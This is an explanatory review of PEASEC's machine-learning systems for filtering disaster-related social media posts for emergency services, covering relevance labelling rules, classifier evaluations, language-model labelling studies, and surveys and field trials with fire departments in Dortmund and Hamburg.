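# PEASEC's machine learning for filtering social media in disasters, and its limits

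## The filtering problem and what counts as a relevant post

PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security) is a research group led by Christian Reuter in the computer science department of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. By its own account, it has more than 40 members, who combine computer science with research on peace and conflict. One of their subjects is crisis informatics, the study of how people and organisations use information technology in disasters. Reuter, Marc-André Kaufhold, Markus Bayer and partners outside Darmstadt have built software that sorts social media posts for emergency services (fire, police, rescue and civil protection organisations, including their control rooms). When a river floods or a chemical plant burns, thousands of people may post about it, and the software is meant to find the few posts that contain information useful to a control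 room.

The work began before PEASEC existed, in EmerGent, an EU-funded project on social media in emergencies that ran from April 2014 to July 2017. Paderborn University's project page, *EmerGent*, gives those dates and mentions nine partners besides Paderborn, the coordinator. They included the University of Siegen (where Reuter and Kaufhold then worked), the software firm Oxford Computer Consultants, the Italian partner IES Solutions and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). TU Darmstadt's *New at the Department* (2017) records Reuter's move from Siegen to a professorship in Darmstadt in 2017. PEASEC dates from the same year. Kaufhold followed, and in 2020 defended a dissertation at Darmstadt that draws on work from both universities. The published version, *Information Refinement Technologies for Crisis Informatics* (2023), reprints the main papers on the software.

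### Too much to read

Information overload occurs when staff receive more information than they can process in the time they have. One example is a large fire at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2011. Helsloot and Groenendaal, whose study Kaufhold summarises, found that most tweets about the fire contained no new relevant information for the authorities. The authorities' own tweets were lost among the many from citizens, so citizens who wanted official information presumably had trouble finding it.

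After the 2015 attacks in Paris, Twitter users wrote about 6.7 million posts with the hashtag #prayforparis within ten hours, according to the *Final Report Summary* on EmerGent from CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds. Reading them at one post a second, day and night, would take eleven weeks. Judging by the hashtag, most expressed sympathy and were of no use to a control room, but an eyewitness could have used the same hashtag, and finding such a post would require checking them.

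EmerGent's researchers also studied floods in six European countries between 2010 and 2015. According to CORDIS, emergency services there had no good systems or procedures for dealing with overload. They also lacked staff, skills and organisational structures for social media work, and often doubted the truth of what circulated, so even a very good filter would have solved only part of the problem.

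Filtering also serves only one part of crisis communication. Reuter, Marx and Pipek, as Kaufhold explains in *Exploring the evolving landscape of human-centred crisis informatics*, divided the whole into four flows, according to who sends and who receives:

- Authorities inform citizens, for example when a fire brigade posts a warning to keep windows shut.
- Citizens help one another, as when neighbours use a Facebook group to find people to fill sandbags.
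- Authorities coordinate among themselves.
- Citizens' posts reach authorities, as when a resident uploads a photo of a flooded underpass and a control room sees it.

The filtering problem concerns communication from citizens to authorities. This communication is awkward because a resident who posts a photo may not be addressing the authorities at all. A dispatcher asks an emergency caller about place and injuries, but someone who posts on social media writes for friends, leaves out what they already know, and may never learn that control room staff read the post.

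### What makes a post relevant

Before a program can separate relevant posts from the rest, someone has to decide what "relevant" means. In *Rapid relevance classification of social media posts in disasters and emergencies*, Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter (2020) reviewed earlier research and found that most publications did not include a full definition. The information scientist Tefko Saracevic had treated relevance as something people grasp intuitively and hardly need to define. Other researchers tied it to what a user needs at a particular moment. On that view, a post about the water level at a bridge is relevant to a crew about to drive across it but hardly relevant to a crew on the other side of town.

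PEASEC defines a relevant post as one that helps an emergency service understand the situation or decide what to do. A post that only interests journalists or comforts relatives does not qualify. PEASEC also separates relevance from quality, as Kaufhold explains in the reprint, because a post can bear directly on a rescue and still be vague or poorly sourced. The relevance filter therefore runs first, and adjustable quality filters can follow.

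The definition still has to be turned into criteria that a person or a program can apply. Some criteria are abstract, such as whether a post is useful, is tactical (helps direct the response) or contributes to a decision. Only a person can apply these, because they require imagining the emergency and asking what a commander would do differently after reading the post. Other criteria are measurable. A program can calculate how far from the incident someone posted and how long before or after it, count characters and retweets, and check for links, pictures or videos.

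Some evidence supports the measurable criteria. In the 2013 flood on the Elbe, de Albuquerque and colleagues found that tweets from within about ten kilometres of severely flooded areas were much more likely to be relevant. Starbird and Palen found that retweeted posts had a stronger connection to the crisis. But these are tendencies, and only about a tenth of Twitter users let the service attach a location to their tweets, according to research Kaufhold cites. The people labelling posts therefore also had to look for place names in the text.

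Two examples in the paper show that relying on a single measurable feature can be badly misleading. On 3 October 2017, the singer Katy Perry posted condolences for the victims of the mass shooting in Las Vegas. The post received about 2,800 retweets because Perry had a large following, but it contained nothing an emergency service could use. During the Red River floods of 2009, someone reported in 88 characters that floodwater had surrounded country residents outside Fargo and that rescues were under way. Control rooms need such reports, but a filter by Abel and colleagues would have discarded this one because it required at least 100 characters. Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter considered the three-word minimum used by Sriram and colleagues far more sensible.

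### The labelling rules

A label records a person's judgement of whether a post is relevant. The classifier learns from these labels, so the rules for assigning them matter as much as any algorithm. Kaufhold reprints the rules with the reasoning behind each.

Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter preferred letting some useless posts through to losing useful ones, so a labeller who is in doubt marks the post as relevant. Imran and colleagues had earlier asked labellers to separate informative tweets from personal ones, and the labellers could not always tell them apart.

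Posts that contain only condolences or only an appeal for donations count as not relevant, while requests for help and offers of help count as relevant. An appeal for donations can be hard to tell apart from a request for help. Under these rules, a post that asks for money for flood victims is not relevant, but one that asks for twenty people with shovels at a particular dyke is, because it changes what someone on the ground can do.

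The definition counts any factual claim about the crisis as relevant, even a false one. If a rumour spreads that the tap water is poisoned, the authorities need to know about it so that they can publish a correction. A filter that removed false claims would hide such rumours from them.

The PEASEC researchers also rejected two restrictions that others had adopted. Verma and colleagues found that tweets useful for understanding a situation tended to be objective, impersonal and formal. Using this as a labelling rule would exclude an eyewitness at a fire who writes in a hurry and ignores grammar. Imran and colleagues excluded every tweet that was not in English, which would make little sense for a flood in Germany.

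The rules cannot express urgency. Every post gets one of two labels, so a post about a trapped family and one about a closed side road can get the same label. People who sort posts by hand draw finer distinctions. During the 2021 flood in Wuppertal, a Virtual Operations Support Team, a group of digital volunteers attached to the emergency operations centre, sorted data from eight platforms into 23 categories and gave priority to posts about threats to public health and safety, according to DKKV, the German Committee for Disaster Reduction. A two-way classifier reduces the number of posts, but people still have to rank those that remain.

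### From labels to a classifier, and how to score it

A relevance classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort posts into relevant and not relevant, an approach called supervised learning. First, a person labels a set of posts. The program then turns each post into numbers, such as how often each word occurs, how long the post is and how far its author was from the incident. A learning algorithm finds patterns in those numbers that separate the two groups, and the program uses the patterns to classify unlabelled posts.

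The abstract criteria therefore affect the program only indirectly. It learns which words and measurements went along with a person's judgement that something was "tactical", without understanding the term. It also learns that person's mistakes and habits.

The method also needs labeled posts in the first hours of a disaster, when few or none exist for that event. Posts labeled in an earlier disaster may fit badly, for instance because people wrote in another language. In 2020 PEASEC addressed this with active learning, in which the classifier selects the posts a person should label next. In the later review, Kaufhold expects large language models, and training methods that need only a few examples, to make the job easier and faster.

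Precision and recall measure how well a classifier performs. Precision is the share of posts the classifier marks as relevant that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant posts that the classifier finds. Suppose a control room has collected 100 posts, of which 20 are relevant, and the classifier marks 25 as relevant.

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
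| Really relevant | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Really not relevant | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 25 marked posts, 16 are relevant, so precision is 64%. The classifier found 16 of the 20 relevant posts, so recall is 80%. Accuracy, the share of all posts it sorted correctly, is 87%, but this makes the classifier look better than it is, because a program that marked every post as not relevant would reach 80% without finding any relevant ones.

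Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. Many classifiers give each post a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which a post counts as relevant. Suppose the operator lowers the cut-off, and the classifier now marks 40 posts as relevant, of which 19 are. Recall rises to 95% and precision falls to just under 48%. Staff read 15 more posts and find three reports they would otherwise have missed.

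Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter would accept that trade-off. Following Habdank and colleagues, they give recall more weight, because an irrelevant post that gets through wastes only a little reading time, whereas nobody sees a relevant post that the filter drops. In a disaster, Kaufhold writes in the reprint, this "could cost lives". The rule that doubtful posts count as relevant also favours recall.

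The argument for prioritizing recall is sound within limits, but the reason for having a filter was overload. With 100,000 posts instead of 100, the looser setting would leave 40,000 for staff to read. They would skim or give up, and so miss reports that the filter had kept. Recall can take priority only when the filter leaves few enough posts for staff to read.

The system first collects posts by keyword, and the classifier processes only those. If a resident writes that the cellar is full and the stairs are gone but uses none of the search terms, the system never collects the post, so recall measured within the collection does not count it as a miss.

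### Two systems, two kinds of evidence

The group's results come from two systems. The Social Media Observatory (SMO) is a web system in which users collect and label posts and train relevance classifiers. It offers active learning and retrains a classifier after users correct its mistakes.

The Emergency Service Interface (ESI) groups posts into alerts and filters them by keyword, relevance and quality. Its relevance filter uses two classifiers that the project team trained beforehand, one for fires and one for floods.

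SMO and ESI share a component for gathering posts, but different people built them. According to Kaufhold, students in Siegen under Reuter designed the early versions of SMO's interface, students in Darmstadt under Kaufhold designed the latest version, and Bayer led the evaluation of the learning algorithms. ESI came out of EmerGent. Matthias Habdank, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Paderborn on monitoring social media, led the design of its architecture. Oxford Computer Consultants did most of the front end, and Siegen, Paderborn, Oxford and IES Solutions all supplied parts of the back end.

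The evidence for SMO is also separate from the evidence for ESI. Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter tested SMO's classifiers on stored Twitter posts from the 2013 European floods and a 2016 fire at a BASF chemical site in Ludwigshafen. Users had tried earlier versions of SMO, before the team added machine learning. Practitioners used ESI in demonstrations, an exercise and field trials with the fire departments of Dortmund and Hamburg. Readers therefore can't infer from a high score on the stored flood posts that ESI works in a control room, or from a fire officer's approval of ESI that active learning works.

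## Tests on posts from two past disasters

The team behind the Social Media Observatory tested its classifiers on tweets from two disasters. The first set contains 3,923 tweets about the 2013 floods, posted between 30 May and 28 June, of which 1,626 were relevant. Many tweets reported water levels or offered help, and many others appealed for donations, which the labelling rules count as not relevant. The second set contains 3,790 tweets, 1,816 of them relevant, about the BASF fire of 17 October 2016, which burned for ten hours and killed five people. Habdank and colleagues had already trained a classifier on the fire tweets, which gave the team a baseline score for comparison. According to Kaufhold, a single expert labelled each set.

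### The random forest

The team's main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to classify a tweet as relevant or not relevant. For example, it might test whether the tweet contains the word "Pegel" (water level), then whether its author was within 50 kilometres of the flood. A single tree tends to learn patterns that occur only by chance in its training tweets. A random forest therefore trains each tree on a different random sample of tweets and features, so that the trees make different mistakes and many of these cancel out in the vote.

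Most of the features were word counts. The software cut each word to its stem and counted how often the stem occurred in a tweet, which produced 10,149 features for the flood set. The team then added the tweet's length, the time between the tweet and the event, and how far the tweet and its author were from the event.

These measurements helped very little. On the flood tweets they raised accuracy from 90.80% to 91.23%, or 17 more tweets sorted correctly out of 3,923. On the fire tweets, length and time raised the number sorted correctly by about nine, and distance did not help, probably because only about half the tweets had a location for the author. Kaufhold nevertheless recommends including such data, partly because the forest did better than Habdank and colleagues' text-only classifier, which had reached about 88% on the fire tweets. But the forest reached 90.08% there with words alone,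 so the measurements can explain only a small part of the improvement. The measurements alone were enough to sort 84% of the flood tweets correctly, so they do carry information, but most of it was apparently in the words already.

The team scored each classifier with tenfold cross-validation. They split the tweets at random into ten equal parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. Each tweet was therefore classified by a random forest that had not trained on it.

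### What the percentages mean in tweets

Kaufhold reports the results as percentages. For the flood set, they correspond to roughly these numbers of tweets:

| Classifier | Relevant tweets missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, cut-off 0.5 | 301 | 42 | 91.23% | 1,110 s |
| Random forest, cut-off 0.3 | 240 | 88 | 91.64% | 1,120 s |
| Random forest, 148 features | 319 | 24 | 91.28% | 204 s |
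| Naive Bayes | 282 | 299 | 85.19% | 264 s |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 recovered 61 relevant tweets and let through 46 more irrelevant ones, a good trade-off for a control room. Staff would have had to read about 1,470 tweets instead of 3,923. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each word as separate evidence, was faster than the full forest but raised more than three times as many false alarms.

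The team built the version with 148 features to make the forest faster. They ranked all features by how much each one reduced uncertainty about the label, and dropped those below a set value. The remaining features included the words "Pegel", "Alarmstufe" (alarm level), "Helfer" (helpers) and "Spende" (donation). The fast version missed 319 relevant tweets, almost one in five, but accuracy hardly changed because fewer false alarms offset most of the extra misses. The fast version was clearly worse by the team's own standard, which puts recall first. A similar reduction on the fire set, to 173 features, raised the number of missed tweets from about 182 to about 227.

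For the forest with a cut-off of 0.5, Kaufhold gives a precision of 91.8% in one table and 96.9% in another, with the same accuracy and recall in both. The counts above use 96.9% because only that figure fits the reported accuracy and recall. A precision of 91.8% would mean about 118 false alarms and an accuracy of 89.3%. The 91.8% figure matches an average of the precision for relevant tweets and the precision for irrelevant ones.

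### How active learning chooses what to label

All these results depend on thousands of labels. Active learning is meant to reduce that number, and in the Social Media Observatory it works as follows:

1. The user sees one post at a time and marks it as relevant or not relevant.
2. A nearest-neighbour model adds the new label to its stock. To score an unlabelled post, it finds the 50 most similar labelled posts and estimates from them how likely the post is to be relevant.
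3. After every third to fifth label, the model scores 50 to 100 randomly chosen unlabelled posts. The user then receives the one closest to 50%, where the model is least certain.
4. The system holds back every fourth or fifth label and uses it to estimate the classifier's quality, which the user can watch on screen.
5. When the user stops, the system trains a random forest on the labelled posts.

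The system needs two models because the full random forest is slow to update. Adding 20 posts to it took 129 seconds, since it learns in batches and has to retrain on the complete set of labels. The nearest-neighbour model is incremental, meaning that it can take in a new label without starting again, and needed three seconds. Two other incremental methods were faster still, but after 200 labels they ranked posts no better than chance. The nearest-neighbour model reached an accuracy of 84.5% after 1,000 labels, against 89.3% for a forest trained on the same labels. The quality estimate on screen was therefore about five points too low, which is safer than being too high.

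To test whether the choice of posts mattered, the team compared forests trained on labels gathered with and without active learning. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random relevant post above a random irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 250 labels from the flood, active learning raised the AUC by 0.2, a very large gain. The gain was much smaller on the fire tweets. Kaufhold suggests this was because ordinary labelling already gave good results there after 200 posts, and because the nearest-neighbour model was slightly less accurate and so may have chosen less useful posts.

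### Does a quarter of the labels suffice?

Kaufhold and colleagues write in their abstract that active learning produced a good flood classifier with a quarter of the labels the traditional approach required. The figure apparently compares 250 labels with 1,000.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the team tested the two forests on different posts. They labelled one set with active learning and another without, then scored each forest by cross-validation within its own set. Kaufhold describes no common set of test posts. Part of the gap in scores may therefore come from one set being easier to classify.

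It is hard to tell which random forest had the easier test set. Active learning selects ambiguous posts, which should make its test set harder and its advantage look too small. But it chose only about 50 to 80 of the first 250 posts, and its choices may have changed the mix of posts in other ways. The team also reports only one labelling session for each condition. The small number of test posts alone can't explain a gap of 0.2, so active learning probably did help on the flood posts. The "quarter" figure is much less certain, and the fire results give no reason to expect the same saving elsewhere.

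A better test would be to set aside perhaps 1,000 random posts before labelling began, score both forests on them after every 50 labels, and repeat the procedure from several random starting points.

### One event, one labeller

Other weaknesses affect the accuracy figures. Cross-validation split each set at random, so a forest could train on tweets from 20 June and classify one from 2 June. In a real flood, a classifier can learn only from earlier posts, and place names, hashtags and needs change from day to day. Training on the first week and testing on the following three would have been much closer to actual use. The team also did not train a forest on the flood and test it on the fire, or the other way round, so the results do not show how well a classifier trained on one disaster works on the next.

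Repeated tweets make the random split a bigger problem. If 30 people pass on the same warning, some copies will probably end up in the training data and others in the test data, so the forest is tested on text it was trained on. Kaufhold points out that many retweets in a test set could greatly improve results, and that earlier researchers did not report how many they had. He does not report the number for his own two sets either.

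The team also used the test data to make several choices. It selected the 148 features using the labels of the whole flood set, including the tweets it later used to test the forest. It picked the cut-off of 0.3 and the best combination of features by comparing scores on the same tweets. Each choice probably made the results look slightly better than they would on new posts.

One person labelled each set, so an accuracy of 91.64% means that the forest's labels matched that person's on 91.64% of the tweets. A second expert's labels might have differed from the first's on as many tweets as the forest's did, particularly on borderline cases such as appeals that mix donations with requests for help. Without a second set of labels, nobody can tell how many of the mismatches are the forest's mistakes.

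Relevant posts also made up an unusually large share of both sets, at 41% and 48%. If only 5% of 10,000 posts were relevant and the flood forest, with its cut-off at 0.3, made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would find 426 of the 500 relevant posts and raise about 364 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 94% to 54%.

### Correcting the classifier during use

The system also offers feedback classification, which lets users correct the finished classifier while they work. Posts classified as not relevant appear in grey. A user who disagrees with a classification ticks the post, and the system retrains the forest with the correction when the user moves to the next page. The reduced set of features helps here by cutting retraining from 129 seconds to under five.

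The team measured the retraining time but did not test whether corrections improve the classifier. Corrections could make it miss more reports. Busy staff will probably read the posts in normal type and skip the grey ones, so they will notice and correct false alarms far more often than missed reports, and the classifier may become stricter as a result. A simple precaution would be to show users a few random grey posts each hour and ask them to check these too.

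### Fewer labels with language models

Bayer and colleagues later tried to get better results from a small number of labels by using data augmentation. A language model writes new examples that resemble the labelled ones, and the classifier trains on both. Larger language models developed since then can also select the posts for a person to label, label posts themselves, or replace the trained classifier.

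*ActiveLLM* (Bayer and Reuter, 2024) took up the first of these. Ordinary active learning has a "cold start" problem because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which posts would be useful until it has learned from some labels. ActiveLLM avoids this by giving a large language model such as GPT-4 a batch of unlabelled posts and asking it to select 32 for a person to label. A smaller language model, BERT, then trains on those 32.

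In the main test, a BERT classifier had to sort tweets about cyber threats by relevance. Trained on 32 randomly chosen, labelled tweets, it reached an average F1 of 0.678. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.) When GPT-4 chose the tweets instead, F1 rose to 0.721, and to 0.733 when the prompt included the labelling guidelines. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. When it asked GPT-4 to explain its decision on every tweet, F1 fell to 0.627, below the score for random selection. In a further test on film reviews, GPT-4's advantage over random selection had largely disappeared after about 100 labels.

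The design was much stronger than in 2020, because Bayer and Reuter scored all versions on the same test data and averaged the main results over 25 runs. But they did not test ActiveLLM on disaster posts.

Other researchers have tested language models on such posts, mostly with HumAID, a collection of about 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Paid workers sorted the tweets into categories such as injured people, damage and urgent needs. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave six models the definitions of nine categories without training them for the task. The GPT models did worst on tweets about floods, and adding examples to the prompt did not consistently improve the results. GPT-4o misclassified 24% of the urgent requests as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts.

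Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, measured how many labels a language model can save. They used ten of the disasters and averaged F1 over all categories, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones:

| Method | Human labels per category | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 5 | 0.423 |
| Small models with GPT-4o's labels | 5 | 0.608 |
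| Small model alone | 50 | 0.606 |
| Small model that also labels posts for itself | 50 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 0.641 |
| Small model alone | all available | 0.678 |

In the second row, GPT-4o labelled the remaining tweets, and two small models trained on its labels and on each other's. Five human labels per category then worked as well as 50. This is a larger reduction in labelling than PEASEC reported for active learning, and the test was fairer because every method was tested on the same held-out tweets. With 50 labels per category, however, the small model did better when it labelled further posts itself than when it had GPT-4o's help.

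GPT-4o alone, without any human labels, also beat the small models that had five human labels per category. The main reasons to train a small model are therefore cost and volume. Ativo and colleagues paid $17.83 to classify 6,463 tweets with GPT-4o. At that rate, classifying the 6.7 million #prayforparis posts would have cost about $18,500. Training a small model with GPT-4o's labels costs about $36 per disaster, and the model can then process any number of posts cheaply. Control room staff would still need some human labels from the current event to find out how many relevant posts either model misses.

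A small model can also run without an internet connection, which a disaster may cut. Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, ran seven language models on a laptop without training them on the task. The best classifier, Qwen3, reached an F1 of 0.894 for reports of injured or dead people but only 0.394 for urgent requests. Another model, Gemma 2, found 82% of the urgent requests, but only 9% of the tweets it labelled as urgent requests were correctly labelled. The flood forest's figures correspond to an F1 of about 0.89, but it only had to separate two categories and had trained on the same event.

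Besides having the models judge relevance, Molek and colleagues had them check each tweet for six facts that responders need, such as the location, the hazards and the number of people affected. From 1,651 urgent requests, Gemma 3 selected 97 tweets, including 16 of the 18 that contained at least four of the facts. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers, which matched one researcher's on 356 of 360 questions. People had already labelled the requests as urgent, so the test left out the errors a model would make in finding them. Because only 18 requests contained at least four of the six facts, staff would have to ask most people for more information before sending help.

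## What emergency staff said in surveys and trials

A filter for social media posts is useful only to emergency services that read such posts, and few European services seem to have done so regularly in 2014. Reuter, Ludwig and colleagues (2016), in *Emergency services' attitudes towards social media*, surveyed 761 staff in 32 countries for EmerGent. While 44% said their organisation "often" or "sometimes" used social media to publish advice on avoiding accidents, only 23% said it searched posts that often to understand an emergency, and 19% said it received messages from the public that often. Almost half said their organisation never received messages this way.

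Two-thirds of the staff agreed that social media could help them understand an emergency, nearly three times the share whose organisations searched it at least sometimes. Distrust may explain part of the gap, since 44% thought that information on social media during an emergency was often unreliable. Lack of time may also contribute, as 27% thought emergency services were too busy to use social media. Two-thirds also considered photos from the public useful, but SMO's classifiers can't assess them.

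### What changed by 2017

The researchers repeated the survey in October 2017. Reuter, Kaufhold and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency service staff and social media*, compared 473 new answers with 696 from 2014. (An early report on the 2014 survey, CORDIS's *How social media can improve emergency service responses*, also gives 696, from 27 countries, so the comparison probably left out answers that arrived later.) The share of staff who answered "often" rose for every purpose:

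| What the organisation used social media for | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing advice on avoiding accidents | 16% | 39% |
| Telling people how to behave during an emergency | 10% | 24% |
| Two-way communication with the public | 11% | 21% |
| Searching posts to understand an emergency | 8% | 17% |
| Receiving messages from the public during an emergency | 5% | 14% |

Sending information was still more common than receiving it. The share of staff who thought emergency services were too busy for social media also rose, from 27% to 33%. The share who thought the information was often unreliable rose from 43% to 48%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

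Both samples consist of people who chose to answer. The researchers sent a link to mailing lists and professional networks, including a federation of fire officers' associations, EENA's staff network and the fire brigades of Dortmund and Ljubljana. An online survey about social media probably attracted staff already interested in it. More than two-thirds of the 2014 answers came from Germany, Slovenia and Poland, so they provide little evidence about most of the other 29 countries.

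The two samples also differed. About seven times as many police staff answered in 2017, and the share of women rose from 8% to 18%. The researchers weighted the answers by type of organisation, age, gender and length of service, but they don't list country. If more of the 2017 answers came from countries where emergency services already used social media heavily, part of the increase would reflect who answered.

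Reuter and colleagues point out that the answers record staff opinions, not what the organisations did. A firefighter may not know whether the press office searches Twitter during a flood. "Often" could mean every day to one person and at every large fire to another. Staff who say that photos would be useful may never have acted on one.

### How ESI turns posts into alerts

The Emergency Service Interface was EmerGent's attempt to make receiving information practical. To reduce information overload, ESI shows staff alerts, which are groups of posts about the same kind of event from roughly the same place and time. Kaufhold, Rupp and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating information overload in social media during conflicts and crises*, describe how it builds them:

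1. The user enters keywords under one of four categories: fire, weather, transport or other. The entry "Dortmund (fire, bomb)" collects posts that contain "Dortmund" and at least one of the other two words. ESI searched Facebook, Google+, Twitter and YouTube.
2. ESI can discard posts from outside a chosen area. A naive Bayes classifier then removes posts it considers irrelevant. The category determines whether ESI uses the classifier for fires or the one for floods.
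3. Each remaining post receives an information quality score between 0 and 1. ESI calculates it from indicators such as the author's number of followers, the age of the post, its readability and whether it includes a picture.
4. ESI looks up the nearest named place for each post that has a location, and groups posts of the same category there into an alert. By default it ignores posts more than two hours old.
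5. The alerts appear in a list and on a map, with their quality marked as high, middle or low. The user can switch off the relevance filter, hide alerts below a chosen quality, or open an alert to read its posts.

Three experts rated 2,500 posts to help set the weights in the quality score. A program then adjusted each indicator's weight until the calculated scores came close enough to the experts' ratings.

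ESI's relevance filter was much weaker than SMO's random forest, which sorted about nine in ten tweets correctly. ESI's classifiers scored 73.3% for fires and 76.1% for floods. The flood score is especially unimpressive because marking every tweet in that set as relevant would have scored 66%. Kaufhold and colleagues write that relying on a single labeller produced "heavily biased data", and that they accepted this because they were aiming for a complete system.

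Grouping can save reading time even with a mediocre filter, since 30 posts about one warehouse fire become one line in a list. But ESI groups posts by category and place without comparing what they describe, so a burning car and a burning factory in the same district could end up in one alert.

### Exercises, demonstrations and field trials

The project interviewed staff about ESI in two rounds. *Semi-Automatic Alerts and Notifications for Emergency Services* (Reuter, Amelunxen and Moi, 2016) reports on 12 interviews in Germany, Poland and Slovenia about an unfinished prototype. Nine participants liked it or thought it would help, and three saw no use for it or were not interested. Nearly all 12 worried that false information might mislead an operation or cause panic. The team then completely redesigned the interface.

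The second round, in 2017, consisted of 21 interviews, mostly with fire services. The participants had seen ESI in very different circumstances:

- Nine interviews followed demonstrations, in which participants tried ESI briefly or looked at screenshots.
- Two followed an exercise at a convention in Salzburg. The audience watched a video of a growing fire and posted pictures of it, while prepared accounts added false and irrelevant messages. Two firefighters, one from Dortmund and one from Ljubljana, used ESI in a mock control room.
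- Ten followed field trials. Dortmund's fire department used ESI for four weeks in March and April, and Hamburg's for four weeks in April and May. Hamburg then asked for another trial during the G20 summit in July, when it expected large protests and riots.

Press officers, the head of the dispatchers and strategic planners used ESI in the field trials alongside their normal duties. Fewer than half of the interviews therefore drew on experience of ESI at work, but the published ratings average all the answers.

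Participants rated how important ESI's functions were for their job, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Receiving citizens' posts averaged 3.05 and informing citizens 3.19. That fits the surveys, in which services sent more than they received, but the difference is so small that it would have disappeared if three people had rated receiving posts one step higher.

Thirteen participants rated the benefit of the alerts as huge, six rated it as moderate, and two saw none. (The paper's text gives other numbers, but only these fit the average it reports.) The strongly positive ratings are encouraging, but participants had seen only a demonstration, so they could judge little more than the idea.

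### Keywords in Dortmund and Hamburg

In the Dortmund field trial, the project team set the keywords in advance, for fire, rescue and severe weather, and left them unchanged for four weeks. One participant complained that ESI missed important events, kept returning the same sources, and often showed information from press offices that was hours or days old.

Hamburg put one officer in charge of keywords. The officer added hashtags and topics as they came up, using social media and the department's own information, and discussed changes with the project's technical experts in a Telegram channel. The final list for fires combined names for Hamburg and its transport network with about 20 terms, including "gas leak", "bomb threat" and "smell". Participants in Hamburg were much more satisfied.

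Kaufhold and colleagues conclude that keeping keywords up to date is a key to success. This is plausible, because no later filter can recover a post that the search never collected. But we can't tell from the trials how much of the difference came from the keywords, because Hamburg is also a larger city, and its staff chose other topics and had regular help from the developers. A fairer test would have run the fixed and updated keywords at the same time in the same city and counted the useful posts found with each list.

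During the G20 summit, ESI produced up to 160 alerts. One of them helped the fire department prepare for a train carrying thousands of protesters. Staff also searched Twitter directly and through TweetDeck, a program for following several Twitter searches at once, and sometimes found specific information faster that way. Two participants in the field trials said alerts were usually no faster than other media and the control room's own systems, with exceptions such as reports of road closures. Kaufhold and colleagues don't report how many posts the 160 alerts contained, so it is unclear how much reading the alerts saved.

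### What staff wanted changed

Many complaints concerned location. Only some posts come with exact coordinates. For others, ESI relied on the outline of a town or a place name in the text, and the map did not show which method it had used. A marker could therefore look precise even if ESI had only placed the post somewhere in Hamburg. Participants also found location too crude a basis for alerts, and one suggested using a post's content and emotional tone as well. When there were many alerts, their markers overlapped. One participant barely used the map because their department already had its own.

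Four participants asked for a sound when a new alert arrived because, as one of them put it, "the system can't be watched the whole time". Without a sound, an alert may go unread for an hour, however good the classifier is. Five participants wanted an archive they could search after an incident. Others wanted to mark alerts as done, pin important ones or attach notes.

Three participants noticed that the quality score tended to favour posts from authorities and the media over those from citizens. This is a serious fault in a system meant to find eyewitnesses, who may have few followers. Seven found the score opaque.

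### What nobody measured

The interviews were a good way to discover such faults, but they were not designed to measure whether ESI improved emergency response. Nobody counted the relevant posts it missed, measured how much work it saved or compared decisions made with and without it. The fire department might have learned about the protesters' train from the police or the railway anyway. The project that built ESI also organised the evaluation, so some participants may have answered more kindly.

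It would have helped if staff had noted when an alert first mentioned an incident and when the first emergency call about it came in. Someone could also have read a random sample of the discarded posts each day to estimate how many relevant posts ESI had removed.

None of these trials involved SMO. Emergency staff do not appear to have tested its machine learning, or its successor, the Open Data Observatory, in any published trial. In the later review, Kaufhold describes the Observatory's feed, map, keyword search, interactive charts and relevance classifiers, but reports no such trial. It is therefore unknown whether dispatchers would find time to label posts during a flood, or label them consistently under pressure.

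### Staff time

More recent evidence suggests that staff time is still the main obstacle. In *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) analysed 153 survey answers collected in 2022, mostly from the United States and Portugal, and interviewed 11 practitioners. Over 75% of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly. This doesn't show growth since 2017, because the questions, countries and professions differed. Only 11% of the answers came from fire services, which dominated the ESI trials.

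As in the earlier surveys, agencies used social media mainly to inform the public. About a quarter of respondents said they monitored it during particular incidents, and fewer than a fifth said they monitored it continuously. The most serious barrier in an emergency operations centre was a lack of staff or management support according to 36% of respondents, and unverified information according to 29%. Many respondents held several roles.

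A filter reduces reading but creates other work. In Hamburg, someone had to maintain the keywords, and with SMO someone would also have to label posts. At ten seconds a post, 250 labels would take about 40 minutes, probably when the control room had the fewest staff to spare.

Volunteers could take over some of this work. Purohit and colleagues recommend formal agreements with trusted groups such as Virtual Operations Support Teams. One such team, in Portugal, monitored fires and shared information with the authorities during the 2022 fire season. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, it worked out where people who had asked for help on social media were.

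### Access to posts

Both PEASEC systems need access to social media posts, which platforms can withdraw. Google closed Google+, one of ESI's four sources, in 2019. Twitter, now X, has restricted free access to the interface that programs use to collect posts, and Purohit and colleagues write that this has made work harder for researchers and practitioners. SMO uses ESI's component for collecting posts, so the restriction affects both systems. An emergency service would have to arrange access before a disaster, and probably pay for it.

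People are also spread across more platforms, some of which are hard to search. Practitioners named WhatsApp, WeChat and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. If residents report a flooded street only in a private WhatsApp group, neither system can find the message. Kaufhold expects platforms and their rules to keep changing, and advises designers to plan for a mix of automatic and manual work.

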